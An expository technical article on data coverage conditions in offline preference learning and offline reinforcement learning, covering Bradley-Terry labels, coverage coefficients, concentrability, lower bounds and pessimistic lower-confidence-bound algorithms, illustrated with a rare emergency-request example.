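# Data coverage in offline preference learning and what it implies for behaviour outside the training data

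## What is learned from comparisons, and what a guarantee promises

Preference training is a late stage of language model training in which a developer adjusts the model to people's judgements of its responses. Annotators read a prompt and two candidate responses and mark the one they prefer. An algorithm then changes the model to make responses like the preferred ones more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training is *offline* when the algorithm uses a fixed set of comparisons and cannot get more from annotators.

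Many theorems describe when offline preference training works, and almost all of them assume data coverage, which roughly means that the comparisons put enough weight on the prompts and responses that matter. A deployed model also receives prompts that no annotator saw, and for some of those a single bad response does serious harm. Whether the theorems are useful for such prompts depends mainly on which distribution the prompts are drawn from and which quantity the theorems average over that distribution.

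### Prompts, responses and labels

The theory treats a whole response as one decision. A prompt x arrives with probability ρ(x), where ρ is the prompt distribution. The model's policy π then gives each possible response y a probability π(y|x). A real model writes one token at a time, but Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Importance of Online Data* that the one-step version is justified because the only "state" is the text written so far, and each new token changes it in a fully predictable way. Treating the finished text as a single choice from a finite but enormous set of responses therefore loses nothing.

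To make one comparison, the developer draws a prompt from ρ and two responses, y₁ and y₂, from a data policy μ. Often μ is simply the reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before preference training. It need not be: Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, let it be a mixture of several models, which is closer to how developers collect comparisons. An annotator then labels the pair, and the standard assumption about the label is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

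P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Here r(x, y) is the true reward, a number for how good the response y is to the prompt x. Nobody observes it directly. Two responses with equal reward each win half the time, and a response that is better by 1 wins about 73% of the time. So if rewards run from 0 to 1, even the best possible response loses to the worst possible one in about a quarter of comparisons. The formula makes the labels noisy, and it also rules out circular preferences, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

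The developer fits a reward model r̂ to the labels, usually by maximum likelihood. This means choosing, from the functions under consideration, the one that makes the recorded labels most probable. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding any amount c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x does not change the probability of any label. Comparisons therefore determine the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt but not the overall level for that prompt, however much data there is. This does no harm when choosing a response, since the choice is always among responses to one prompt.

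In the last step the developer trains the policy to earn a high score from r̂ without straying too far from π_ref. The usual measure of straying is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. At a prompt x it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves probability onto responses that were unlikely under π_ref. Training maximises the average of r̂ minus a penalty of β times this divergence, where the developer picks β. (Some methods skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons.) The reward and the penalty are both averaged over prompts drawn from ρ, so a prompt with a tiny ρ(x) has little effect on either, and the penalty gives it no special protection.

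### Value, regret and the guarantee

The true value of a policy, J(π), is the average true reward it earns when prompts come from ρ and responses from π. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use J in this plain sense, whereas Song and colleagues subtract the KL penalty inside J. The plain sense is the one used here. If π̂ is the policy that comes out of training and π† is some policy to compare it with, the regret is

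regret = J(π†) − J(π̂).

The comparator π† might be the best policy there is, or just a decent one that the data happen to cover well. (In other parts of reinforcement learning "regret" means the total loss a learner runs up while it is still learning. Offline training produces a single policy at the end, so there is nothing to add up.)

A typical theorem gives a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bound on regret. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) defines this to mean that, given a stated amount of data, the algorithm returns a policy whose value is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability δ allows for an unlucky dataset, while ε limits the shortfall in J, which is an average over prompts. With rewards between 0 and 1, a regret of 0.01 could therefore mean a slightly worse response to every prompt, or a perfect response to 99% of prompts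 and the worst possible response to the rest.

Steier recommends guarantees of this kind for settings where mistakes can do serious harm, such as clinical trials and self-driving cars, because a guarantee on cumulative regret allows many bad decisions along the way. That is a fair reason to prefer them, but they still average over starting states, since Steier defines the shortfall from a starting state drawn at random. Chen and colleagues often use a stronger standard when estimating how well a policy will do, measuring the largest error over all starting states. Their monograph deals mainly with problems that have a finite list of states, where it is reasonable to ask for data on each one. If the states are prompts, the same standard would require the developer to know something about every prompt.

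### Carrying an error over to a new distribution

How does accuracy on the comparisons turn into a bound on regret? Write Ĵ(π) for the value that the reward model assigns to a policy, and suppose for simplicity that training picks the π̂ with the highest Ĵ. Then Ĵ(π†) is at most Ĵ(π̂), and so

regret ≤ [J(π†) − Ĵ(π†)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

Each bracket is an average error of the reward model, the left one over responses from the comparator and the right one over responses from the trained policy. Maximum likelihood, however, makes r̂ accurate on responses from the data policy μ. One inequality relates the error on those responses to the errors in the brackets, and nearly every result on the subject relies on some form of it.

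Let P be the distribution of prompt-response pairs in the data, and Q the distribution of pairs one cares about. Let e(x, y) be the size of the reward model's error, |r̂(x, y) − r(x, y)|, and let w(x, y) = Q(x, y) / P(x, y), the factor by which Q weights a pair more heavily than the data do. This ratio makes sense only if P is positive wherever Q is. Given that, reweighting turns an average under Q into an average under P:

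average of e under Q = average of w·e under P.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the root mean squares of its factors, then gives

average of w·e under P ≤ √(average of w² under P) × √(average of e² under P).

Call the average of w² under P the coverage coefficient, C. The result is

**average error under Q ≤ √C × root mean squared error under P.**

The average of w² under P equals the average of w under Q, so C is the average factor by which the data under-represent what occurs under Q. If Q and P are the same, C is 1 and the data under-represent nothing. If Q is P restricted to some fraction p of the data, C is 1/p.

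Tang and colleagues prove the inequality in this form and use it to bound what they call reward shift error. Their symbol C(θ) stands for the square root of the coefficient, so their bound has no root over it. Huang and colleagues apply the same step to the difference in reward between a response from the new policy and one from π_ref, which cancels the unknown level c(x). Their bound is looser by a constant factor because they have to cap extreme values of the estimated differences.

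The two brackets in the regret bound require C for two policies, the comparator and the trained policy. The comparator is fixed in advance, but the trained policy is unknown until training ends. One can either assume that the data cover every policy that training might return (all-policy concentrability) or design the algorithm so that only the comparator's coverage matters (single-policy concentrability).

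### An emergency request

Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons, with true rewards between 0 and 1, and a reward model whose mean squared error on the data distribution is 0.0001. Its typical error is then 0.01, which is very good. The developer would have to assume this figure because, as Tang and colleagues remark, preference labels do not normally reveal the error against the true reward. Suppose also that each draw from the developer's pool of prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular emergency request, such as a message from someone whose friend has stopped breathing.

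If Q puts all its weight on the emergency request, with responses drawn as in the data, the ratio w is 1,000,000 on that request and 0 everywhere else. C is then 1,000,000 and √C is 1,000, so the inequality bounds the average error by 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, no error can exceed 1 anyway, so the bound adds no information.

The inequality is not crude here, because the reward model could get the emergency request exactly backwards and keep its excellent overall score. If the model were off by 1 on every response to that request, the largest possible error, its mean squared error would rise by one millionth, a hundredth of the 0.0001 it already has.

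To bring the bound down to 0.1, the root mean squared error has to fall to 0.0001, so the mean squared error has to fall by a factor of ten thousand, to 0.00000001. In the analysis by Huang and colleagues, the bound on the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, so on that scaling the developer would need about a billion of them. A billion draws from this pool would contain roughly a thousand copies of the emergency request, so the guarantee becomes informative at about the point where annotators have already judged that request many times. With 100,000 comparisons, the expected number of copies is 0.1, so most likely there are none.

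This calculation is optimistic because it assumes the policy answers the emergency with the same mix of responses as the data policy. If training instead settles on a single response that the data policy gave only one time in a hundred, C rises to 100,000,000 and the bound rises to 100.

### Three gaps in the data

That last step mixed two kinds of mismatch, which Tang and colleagues separate by bounding √C by a product of two factors. One factor depends only on how the deployment prompts differ from the annotation prompts, and the other only on how far the trained policy's responses differ from the data policy's at the prompt where they differ most. They note that the two mismatches have different causes and call for different remedies. For rare, high-stakes situations, it also helps to distinguish prompts that are rare in the annotation pool from prompts that are absent from it.

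**A familiar prompt with an unseen response.** Annotators have judged many answers to the prompt, but training pushes the policy towards an answer unlike any of them. The ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) is large but rarely infinite, because a language model ordinarily gives every string of tokens some positive probability. Most of the theory of preference training is about this gap in coverage, and a developer can at least look for it by sampling from the new policy on the old prompts.

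**The emergency request is a prompt that is possible but rare in the data.** The ratio is again large but finite, and more data from the same pool would eventually close the gap. An average error bound can hide this gap. Suppose that after deployment the emergency becomes a thousand times more common, rising from one request in a million to one in a thousand, while all other requests keep their proportions and the policy still responds as the data policy did. The coverage coefficient for deployment as a whole rises only from 1 to about 2, and the bound on the average error from 0.01 to about 0.014. The bound for the emergency request alone is as uninformative as before.

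A deployed model may receive prompts that the collection process could never have produced. For example, the pool might have held only short questions typed by people, while the model now reads the output of a program that did not exist at the time. Then P is zero at some prompts where Q is not, so the ratio w is undefined there and the derivation fails at its first line, giving no bound. Tang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that Q is "absolutely continuous" with respect to P, meaning that anything with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Steier, summarising the offline theory, writes that an infinite coefficient makes consistent policy improvement impossible without further assumptions. The average error can still be small if such prompts are rare, because no error exceeds 1 and a fraction q of unreachable prompts therefore adds at most q to the average.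 But this does not tell us what happens on those prompts.

If a prompt is missing from the dataset, we cannot tell whether it is rare or unreachable without knowing how the developer gathered the prompts. The difference matters because a larger sample from the same pool helps only if the prompt is rare.

Most of the standard theorems use the same distribution ρ for annotation prompts and deployment prompts, so they cannot express a difference between the two. Song and colleagues draw the comparison prompts from ρ and evaluate the policy on ρ. Huang and colleagues do the same, and also assume, "without loss of generality", that ρ(x) is positive for every prompt. That assumption is harmless within the theorem, because a prompt with probability zero doesn't contribute to the average. In the inequality, the shared ρ cancels out of the ratio w and leaves π(y|x)/μ(y|x), so the coverage coefficient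 in these papers measures only mismatch in responses. The current textbook treatment by Chen and colleagues also defines the value of a policy under a single ρ.

There are exceptions. Tang and colleagues use separate distributions for labelling and evaluation. *TPO* (2026), a paper on making preference training robust to changes in its data, lists shifts in prompts as a separate problem, alongside shifts in which groups of people use the model and in their preferences. It notes that the standard direct method fits the recorded comparisons without explicitly allowing for a difference between training and deployment.

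The single ρ is easy to miss because the coverage conditions sound so broad. The strongest condition in Song and colleagues' paper, "global coverage", requires that no policy put more than a fixed multiple of the reference policy's probability on any response, but it applies only to prompts with ρ(x) > 0. Even if a model satisfies global coverage, the theorem does not apply to a prompt that the annotation pool could not contain.

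## Learning from logged data when every policy must be covered, 2003 to 2022

The coverage conditions in preference-learning theorems come from an older problem, in which a decision also affects which situation comes next. For example, a robot that turns left at a junction sees different corridors from one that turns right. The distribution of situations then depends on the policy instead of being a fixed ρ, and a policy learned from old records can reach situations that aren't in those records. From 2003 onwards, theorists handled this by assuming that the data cover everything any policy could reach.

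### Decisions that change later situations

A Markov decision process is a multi-step decision problem. At each step, the learner observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′. The new state is random, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. In some papers the process ends after a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon. In others it runs forever, but a reward that arrives h steps from now is multiplied by γ^h, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) then serves as a horizon; for γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps.

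A policy's occupancy measure describes where it spends its time:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum, over steps h, of γ^h × P(π is in s and takes a at step h)

The value J(π) is the average reward under this distribution, divided by 1 − γ. Two policies share the same prompts in the one-step setting, but here they can start in the same state and have occupancies that barely overlap.

The standard algorithm for learning from such records is fitted Q-iteration. It estimates Q*(s, a), the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. This function satisfies the Bellman equation,

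Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the average, over next states s′, of max Q*(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The dataset consists of records (s, a, r, s′), and the developer picks a class F of candidate functions, such as a neural network with adjustable weights. Fitted Q-iteration starts from any f₀ in F. In round k it computes the target r + γ max f_{k−1}(s′, a′) for each record, and then takes as f_k the function in F that predicts these targets from (s, a) with the smallest squared error. After the last round the learner acts greedily, which means choosing the action with the highest estimate in each state. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, describe DQN, the deep-learning method known for playing Atari games, as close to a neural-network version of this procedure.

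### How errors spread from round to round

Each regression makes an error, which enters the targets for the next one. If f_{k−1} is within 0.01 of the truth at every state, the new targets are off by at most 0.01γ, so the error does not grow. But regression only controls the average error on the data. If a dataset is spread evenly over 100 states, an estimate that is exact on 99 of them and too high by 1 on the last has an average error of 0.01. If some action leads from every state to the last one, the next round's targets for that action are too high by γ everywhere, so an average error of 0.01 has become an error of nearly 1. The factor of 100 is the ratio between how often that action leads to the last state (always) and how often that state appears in the data (1% of the time).

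Before 2003, the known guarantees assumed a bound on the maximum error, which regression does not provide. *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration* (Munos, 2003) replaced the maximum with the kind of averaged squared error that regression minimises. This requires an assumption about how the data relate to the dynamics. In its simplest form, the assumption is that no action in any state leads to a next state with more than a constant C_μ times the probability that the data distribution μ gives that next state.

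Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, relaxed this to a condition on whole sequences of steps. Start from a distribution ρ, follow one policy for a step, another for the next, and so on for m steps. Their coefficient c(m) is the largest possible ratio between the resulting probability of a state and its probability in the data. It has to allow for a different policy at each step because the greedy policy changes from round to round, and an error in round k reaches the final answer through the transitions of all the greedy policies that come after it. Their main theorem bounds the loss by

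[2γ / (1 − γ)²] × C^{1/p} × (inherent Bellman error) + ε,

where C is a discounted sum of the c(m), p fixes which kind of average measures the error, and ε shrinks as the sample grows. At γ = 0.99 the first factor is 19,800.

The inherent Bellman error measures how far a single exact update can take a function outside the class F. It is zero when F contains the update of each of its members, a property called completeness. Realizability, meaning that F contains Q*, is not enough for the basic algorithm. Munos and Szepesvári recall counterexamples from the 1990s in which F contains the optimal value function and the updates are exact, but the estimates still diverge. Completeness is an awkward assumption, however, because adding functions to F can destroy completeness but never harms realizability, as Chen and Jiang observe.

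Munos and Szepesvári distinguished two distributions that most preference theorems merge: μ, from which samples are drawn, and ρ, which gives more weight to states where performance matters more. Someone who cares about emergencies can concentrate ρ on them and use c(m) to see how much the guarantee weakens. Under the simpler condition with C_μ, they also bound the loss at the worst state, which would be a useful guarantee for rare, high-stakes requests. However, this result requires a simulator that can sample the consequences of any action in any state, and it requires random transitions. Developers of language models usually have neither. C_μ shrinks as transitions become more random, and Munos and Szepesvári warn that the condition excludes systems that are even partly deterministic. In text generation, the transitions are fully deterministic, so if N different texts can come next, μ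 gives at least one of them a probability of 1/N or less, and C_μ is at least N.

### The error of the learned policy

Why cover *every* policy, when the aim is to find one good one? Write Tf for the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with f in place of Q*, so that f − Tf is the amount by which f overvalues an action compared with its own estimate one step later. Adding up these discrepancies along a policy's path gives the total amount by which f misjudges that policy. Since the learner is greedy, f also rates the learned policy π_f at least as highly at the start as the optimal policy π*. Together these facts give

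J(π*) − J(π_f) ≤ [1/(1 − γ)] × { average of (Tf − f) under d^{π*} + average of (f − Tf) under d^{π_f} }.

These two averages are the multi-step version of the two brackets in the one-step regret bound. One measures how much f undervalues the optimal policy's actions, and data from a competent policy can keep it small. The other measures how much f overvalues the actions of the learned policy, π_f, over states that aren't known until training ends. The learner chooses π_f because f assigns it a high value, so training tends to favour actions that f overvalues, and f is most likely to overvalue actions with few records.

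*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Additional Covering Distributions* (Mao, 2023) gives a small example in which a learner earns nothing even though the data cover one optimal policy. From the starting state, going right leads to a state that pays 1 per step forever. Going left leads to a second junction, where another left turn reaches a state that pays slightly more, 1/γ per step, to make up for the delay. Both routes are optimal. The data cover only the start and the state on the right. Going left at the start is an optimal choice when judged at any state in the data, but a learner that does so has no information at the second junction, turns right, and earns nothing. Mao points out that we can tell the learned policy does well only if the data include the paths it takes, yet the policy itself depends on a random dataset.

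The theorists' solution was to require the data to cover every candidate. Chen and Jiang's statement of the condition, now the usual one, calls a distribution over state-action pairs *admissible* if some policy produces it after some number of steps. All-policy concentrability then requires that

ν(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C for every admissible ν and every pair (s, a).

With this and completeness, they prove that fitted Q-iteration comes within a fraction ε of the maximum possible value, with probability 1 − δ, from a number of records proportional to

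C × ln(|F|/δ) / [ε² (1 − γ)⁴],

where |F| is the number of functions in the class. The number of states does not appear, which is the attraction of the result, but the data requirement is proportional to C. Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári (2010), in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, replaced the largest ratio with the expected squared ratio, the form of the coverage coefficient used for the emergency request. That helps when only a few pairs have extreme ratios. It does not change which policies the data must cover.

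A two-action example in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) brings out how wasteful the condition is. Suppose the data mostly show the good action. Finding a good policy should then be easy, yet C has to allow for the policy that always takes the bad one. If the bad action makes up one record in 10,000, C is 10,000. Over many steps the coefficient can grow exponentially with the horizon. (Pessimism, which marks down poorly supported actions, later removed the need to cover such policies.)

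With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible text responses of 100 tokens. Any data policy gives at least one of these a probability of 10^−470 or less, so a policy that always gives that response has a ratio of at least 10^470. The lowest possible coefficient is therefore about 10^470, which is achieved by spreading the data uniformly. Nearly all of these responses are gibberish that no developer wants to cover, but the condition as stated includes the policies that produce them. Excluding those policies requires restricting what training can return. The "global coverage" that Song and colleagues need for direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the comparisons, is the one-step form of the same coverage condition.

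### Limits that no algorithm can avoid

Chen and Jiang used a tree to show that no algorithm can succeed with less coverage on problems without further structure. Every state offers |A| actions, each leading to a different branch, and after H steps the learner reaches a leaf. Each leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability one half, except for one leaf where the probability is higher by ε. Finding that leaf is the same as finding the best of |A|^H slot machines, which takes on the order of |A|^H/ε² samples. This holds even for the most favourable data distribution, and even if the learner can choose each query after seeing the previous result. The result is consistent with the positive theorem because in the tree C is exponential in H for every possible dataset.

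The tree has the same structure as text generation, with the prompt as the root, each token choosing a branch, and the reward arriving at the leaf. With 50,000 tokens and 100 steps, the bound is again of order 10^470, although the positive theorem depends on the logarithm of the size of the function class, which is only 100 × ln 50,000, or about 1,082. The tree is hopeless because no leaf carries information about any other. Good and bad responses to a real prompt do have features in common, so a reward model that picks up on them can judge responses it has not seen. How well it judges them depends on how it generalises, which a density ratio does not measure.

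Chen and Jiang also asked whether completeness is necessary. They conjectured that coverage and realizability alone are not enough for methods that work through value functions, but could not prove it. They showed that two natural ways of constructing a proof must fail, and that a learner with a class of full models of the environment, including its transitions, needs only coverage and realizability.

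Two papers from 2020 describe each state-action pair by d numbers, its features, and assume that values are linear in these features. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assumed that this holds for every policy and that the data cover all directions in feature space as evenly as mathematically possible. Estimating the value of a given policy to within a constant can still take (d/2)^H samples, where H is the number of steps. With 100 features and 20 steps, that is about 10^34. They call the cause geometric error amplification. The estimate for each step is used in the target for the step before, so an error at the last step can be multiplied at every earlier one. Finding a good policy is no easier than evaluating one, because if the learner must first choose between a certain reward of 0.5 and entering the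 hard problem, it has to know what the hard problem is worth.

Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, gave the learner even more help. An oracle that knows the whole family of problems picks the best fixed set of queries, and each query returns the exact reward and transition probabilities, so there is no statistical noise. With an infinite horizon, the learner may still need roughly [1/(1 − γ)]^d queries, which is 10^20 for γ = 0.99 and d = 10 features. In ordinary regression, an observation gives the value of one feature vector φ(s, a). In a multi-step problem, the learner sees only the reward, which by the Bellman equation gives information about the difference φ(s, a) − γφ(s′, a′). If the next features resemble the current ones, most of the signal cancels. Zanette constructs problems in which this cancellation confines the decisive information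 to a tiny region of feature space, and the region's location varies from problem to problem. No fixed dataset of reasonable size can cover every possible location, although a learner that adapts its queries can easily find the right one.

Neither result settled the conjecture, because poor coverage could still explain the failures. Covering feature directions evenly is a weaker condition than concentrability, and in Zanette's problems no dataset satisfies concentrability.

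### Coverage of states that no policy reaches

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved the conjecture with a problem in which learning fails even though coverage is good and the function class has only two members. The only decision that matters comes at the start. Action 1 leads to a state W that gives a known reward forever. There are a huge number of intermediate states, and action 2 leads only to those in a hidden subset, the *planted* states. From a planted state, the process moves with probability α to X, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and otherwise to Y, which gives no reward.

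No policy can reach the unplanted states. A process that began in one would move to Z with probability β and otherwise to Y. Z gives a reward of α/β per step, which makes all intermediate states equally valuable, because β × α/β = α. The value function therefore doesn't depend on which states are planted.

The problem comes in two versions, and the learner has to work out which one it faces.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
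|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X (α) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z (β) | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Logged moves from intermediate states that end in X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Logged moves that end in Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Logged moves that end in Y | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Better opening action | 1 | 2 |

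The dataset samples the intermediate states evenly, planted and unplanted alike, and records where each one leads. X, Y and Z then appear equally often in both versions. The reward in Z would reveal the answer, but since no policy reaches Z, concentrability does not require records of it, and the dataset has none. The remaining clue comes from states that are recorded more than once. A state that has led to X must be planted, so a second record from it carries information about α. When the states vastly outnumber the records, such repeats are very rare. Foster and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) records, where S is the number of states, even though C is at most 16. Since S can be arbitrarily large, no guarantee in terms of C and the size of F alone is possible.

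The extra records, from unreachable states, make α hard to detect. If the records came only from policies that started at the beginning, every intermediate state in them would be a planted one, and a modest number of records would reveal α. Foster and colleagues call this over-coverage and credit Xie and Jiang with noticing it earlier in 2021. Restricting the data to states that some mixture of policies visits does not fully solve the problem. In a more elaborate construction, the records favour states that are reachable but improbable, and the number of records needed is either polynomial in the number of states or exponential in C or in the effective horizon.

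In multi-step problems, a small coverage coefficient guarantees little by itself. One can also assume completeness, as the older theorems did, or strengthen the coverage condition. Xie and Jiang needed only realizability because they returned to a coverage condition much like the one from 2003, which bounds the ratio between the probability of each single transition and the data distribution. The difficulty persists in later work. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) gives calibration guarantees that don't require completeness, but one of its bounds for refining the estimates still contains an inherent Bellman error.

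### One response or many steps

Much of this difficulty disappears if a model gives one response and the interaction ends. With no next state, the update Tf equals r for every f, so completeness reduces to realizability and no error can enter a later target. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary least squares succeeds under their conditions when H = 1. Zanette's hard problems require an infinite horizon, and the construction by Foster and colleagues takes three steps. Treating each token as a step does not bring the difficulty back, because it depends on random transitions. Appending a token is a deterministic transition, and coverage and realizability are then enough.

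In the tree, however, treating the whole response as one action does not reduce the coefficient, because the tree's |A|^H leaves become |A|^H actions. The learned policy's own error also remains, since training still picks responses that the reward model may overrate.

The other barriers become possible again once a model acts over many steps. An agent that searches the web, runs code or negotiates with a customer receives inputs that depend on its earlier actions and partly on chance. Its mistakes can take it to states that nobody logged. Its logs may also pool records from several older systems, including situations that the new agent cannot reach. The theorem does not establish whether real logs ever hide information as thoroughly as the planted subset does, which is an empirical question.

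Agents bring a further difficulty, because the label often applies to a whole trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions. The developer knows that the task succeeded, or that a person preferred one run to another, but not which steps were responsible. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study the case where the goal is the sum of the rewards over H steps and each trajectory has one noisy score for the total. Their algorithm needs about H⁴C/ε² trajectories, where C refers only to the best policy because the algorithm is pessimistic. They prove that the factor H⁴ is unavoidable. With a reward label at every step, the corresponding lower bound is H³, so a 50-step task needs about 50 times as many trajectories if only the total is known. Their hard case is a deterministic chain with two actions per step and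 C at most 2, so poor coverage does not explain the difficulty.

Preferences between pairs of trajectories give the same dependence on H and C, except for constants determined by how the labels are generated. Those constants may matter for long tasks. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, a trajectory that is better by 20 loses about twice in a billion comparisons, so the labels give almost no information about whether the gap is 20 or 25.

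Learning is much harder if a trajectory counts as a success only when every step succeeds, a natural objective when a single wrong step is unacceptable. Ren and Xie prove that the number of trajectories needed can then grow as 2^H, again with deterministic transitions and C at most 2. A lock with H two-position dials, which the data policy sets at random, shows why. Each dial is in the right position half the time, so coverage of each step is excellent. But the whole combination is right only once in 2^H attempts on average, and every other attempt gets the same label, failure. For 30 steps, their bound implies that a learner needs more than 268 million trajectories to get its expected regret below 1/8. They also identify objectives that remain tractable, using a coefficient that compares differences in the per-step rewards with the differences that remain in the final outcome. That coefficient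 is exponentially large for the lock, although the combination would be easy to learn if each dial were labelled separately.

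## Pessimism and coverage of a single policy, 2020 to 2021

The older theorems required data on every policy because a greedy learner tends to pick actions that it overvalues. From 2020 onwards, several groups instead developed algorithms that subtract a penalty from each estimate, with a larger penalty where there are fewer records. The data then need to cover only one good policy, which doesn't have to be known in advance.

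### The lower-confidence-bound rule

Start with a single prompt and m possible responses. Each record in the dataset consists of a response and a noisy reward between 0 and 1. (Comparisons between responses carry less direct information, and theorists extended the idea to them later.) Write N(y) for the number of records of response y, and r̂(y) for their average reward. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true mean, implies that with probability at least 1 − δ every average lies within

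b(y) = √[ln(2m/δ) / (2N(y))]

of the true reward r(y). A greedy learner picks the response with the highest r̂(y). The lower-confidence-bound rule picks the one with the highest

L(y) = r̂(y) − b(y),

which is roughly the lowest reward that is still plausible given the records.

Suppose the data contain 10,000 records of one response, with an average reward of 0.60, and 4 records of another, with an average of 0.75. At 99% confidence the penalties are about 0.017 and 0.865, so the lower bounds are about 0.58 and −0.12. The greedy learner picks the second response and the rule picks the first. The second response may still be better, since four records are compatible with any true average reward between 0 and 1. If its observed average stayed at 0.75, the rule would switch to it once it had 108 records.

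The proof that this works takes three lines, and Chen and colleagues include a version of it in their monograph. Let ŷ be the response that the rule picks and y† any response we want to compare it with. If every average is within its penalty of the truth, then

r(y†) − r(ŷ) ≤ r(y†) − L(ŷ), because L(ŷ) is at most r(ŷ),

≤ r(y†) − L(y†), because ŷ has the highest L,

≤ 2b(y†), because r̂(y†) is within b(y†) of r(y†).

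The regret is therefore at most twice the penalty on the good response. This bound holds however few records there are of ŷ, or of any response other than the good one, because the penalised estimate never exceeds the learned policy's true value. In the example, the rule's choice is at most 0.035 worse than the common response. The bound against the rare response is 1.73, which is too large to be informative.

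Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call the error that the penalty removes "spurious correlation". The same noise in the dataset affects both which response looks best and how wrong its estimate is. If a response were picked without looking at the data, the error in its estimate would average zero. But suppose there are 1,000 responses with a true reward of 0, one record of each, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 3.2 on average, and a greedy learner picks the response with that estimate. Algorithms that collect their own data often add a term of the same form as b(y), which leads them to try actions they know little about. An offline learner cannot try actions, so Jin and colleagues subtract the term instead.

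### Coverage of one policy

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, built a coverage condition around this property. For a policy π, they define C^π as the smallest number such that

d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C^π for every state s and action a,

where μ(s, a) is the probability of that pair in the data. Single-policy concentrability assumes that C^π is finite for one good policy, usually the optimal one, whereas the older condition needs a bound on the largest C^π over all policies. With one prompt and a comparator that always gives the response y†, the coefficient is simply 1/μ(y†). If the data match the record counts in the two-response example, it is about 1.0004 for the common response and 2,501 for the rare one.

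A greedy learner, which picks the response with the highest average reward, can do badly even when the data cover the best response well. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any dataset size of at least 500 there is a one-prompt problem, with C at most 1.1, in which this learner's expected regret is nearly 0.3. They illustrate the cause with a good response that always earns 0.5 and poor ones that earn 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the dataset has one record for each of ten poor responses, there is a 94% chance that at least one of those records is a 1, in which case the greedy learner picks a poor response. Adding records of the good response does not lower that chance. At 99% confidence, the lower-confidence-bound rule subtracts a penalty of nearly 2 from a response with a single record, so it cannot pick any of the poor ones.

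For the rule itself, the bound follows from the three-line proof. Of N records, about N/C show the good response, and putting that number into the penalty gives

regret ≤ 2√[C ln(2m/δ) / N],

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, once N is at least 8C ln(1/δ). (The constant leaves room for the good response to turn up less often than expected.) With C = 10, two responses and δ = 0.01, about 24,000 records guarantee a regret of at most 0.1. A million responses instead of two would raise that to about 76,000, because m appears only inside a logarithm. Raising C from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the requirement by 100. The rule does not need to know C.

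Rashidinejad and colleagues show that this guarantee is the best possible, up to a logarithmic factor, when C is at least 2, because no algorithm can guarantee a regret below a constant times √(C/N) on every such problem. When C is below 2, the best response makes up more than half of the data. If C is known to be below 2, an algorithm can therefore pick the most frequent response and ignore the rewards, and its regret shrinks exponentially with N. At C = 1.5 and 100 records, the regret is at most 0.003, whereas √(C/N) is 0.12. This method can fail completely when C is above 2.

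They also prove that no setting of the penalty makes the rule optimal at every level of coverage. With a very large penalty, the rule picks the most frequent response, and with a very small one, it behaves like the greedy learner. To match the exponential rate at C = 1.5, the penalty has to grow so quickly with the size of the dataset that the regret on another problem, with C = 6, shrinks more slowly than 1/√N. A developer who does not know how good the data policy was therefore has to choose which level of coverage to tune the penalty for. This limitation applies only to problems with a single prompt.

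### Many prompts

In a contextual bandit, where there are many prompts and one response to each, the rule applies the same calculation at every prompt. The coefficient C is then the largest value, over prompts x, of ρ(x) / μ(x, y†), where y† is the best response to x and μ(x, y†) is the share of records that contain this prompt with this response. The prompts in the data need not follow ρ, so C also reflects any mismatch in prompts, which most of the preference theorems leave out. If an emergency request makes up one in a thousand deployment prompts but one in a million records, C is at least 1,000, even if the data policy always gave the best response to it.

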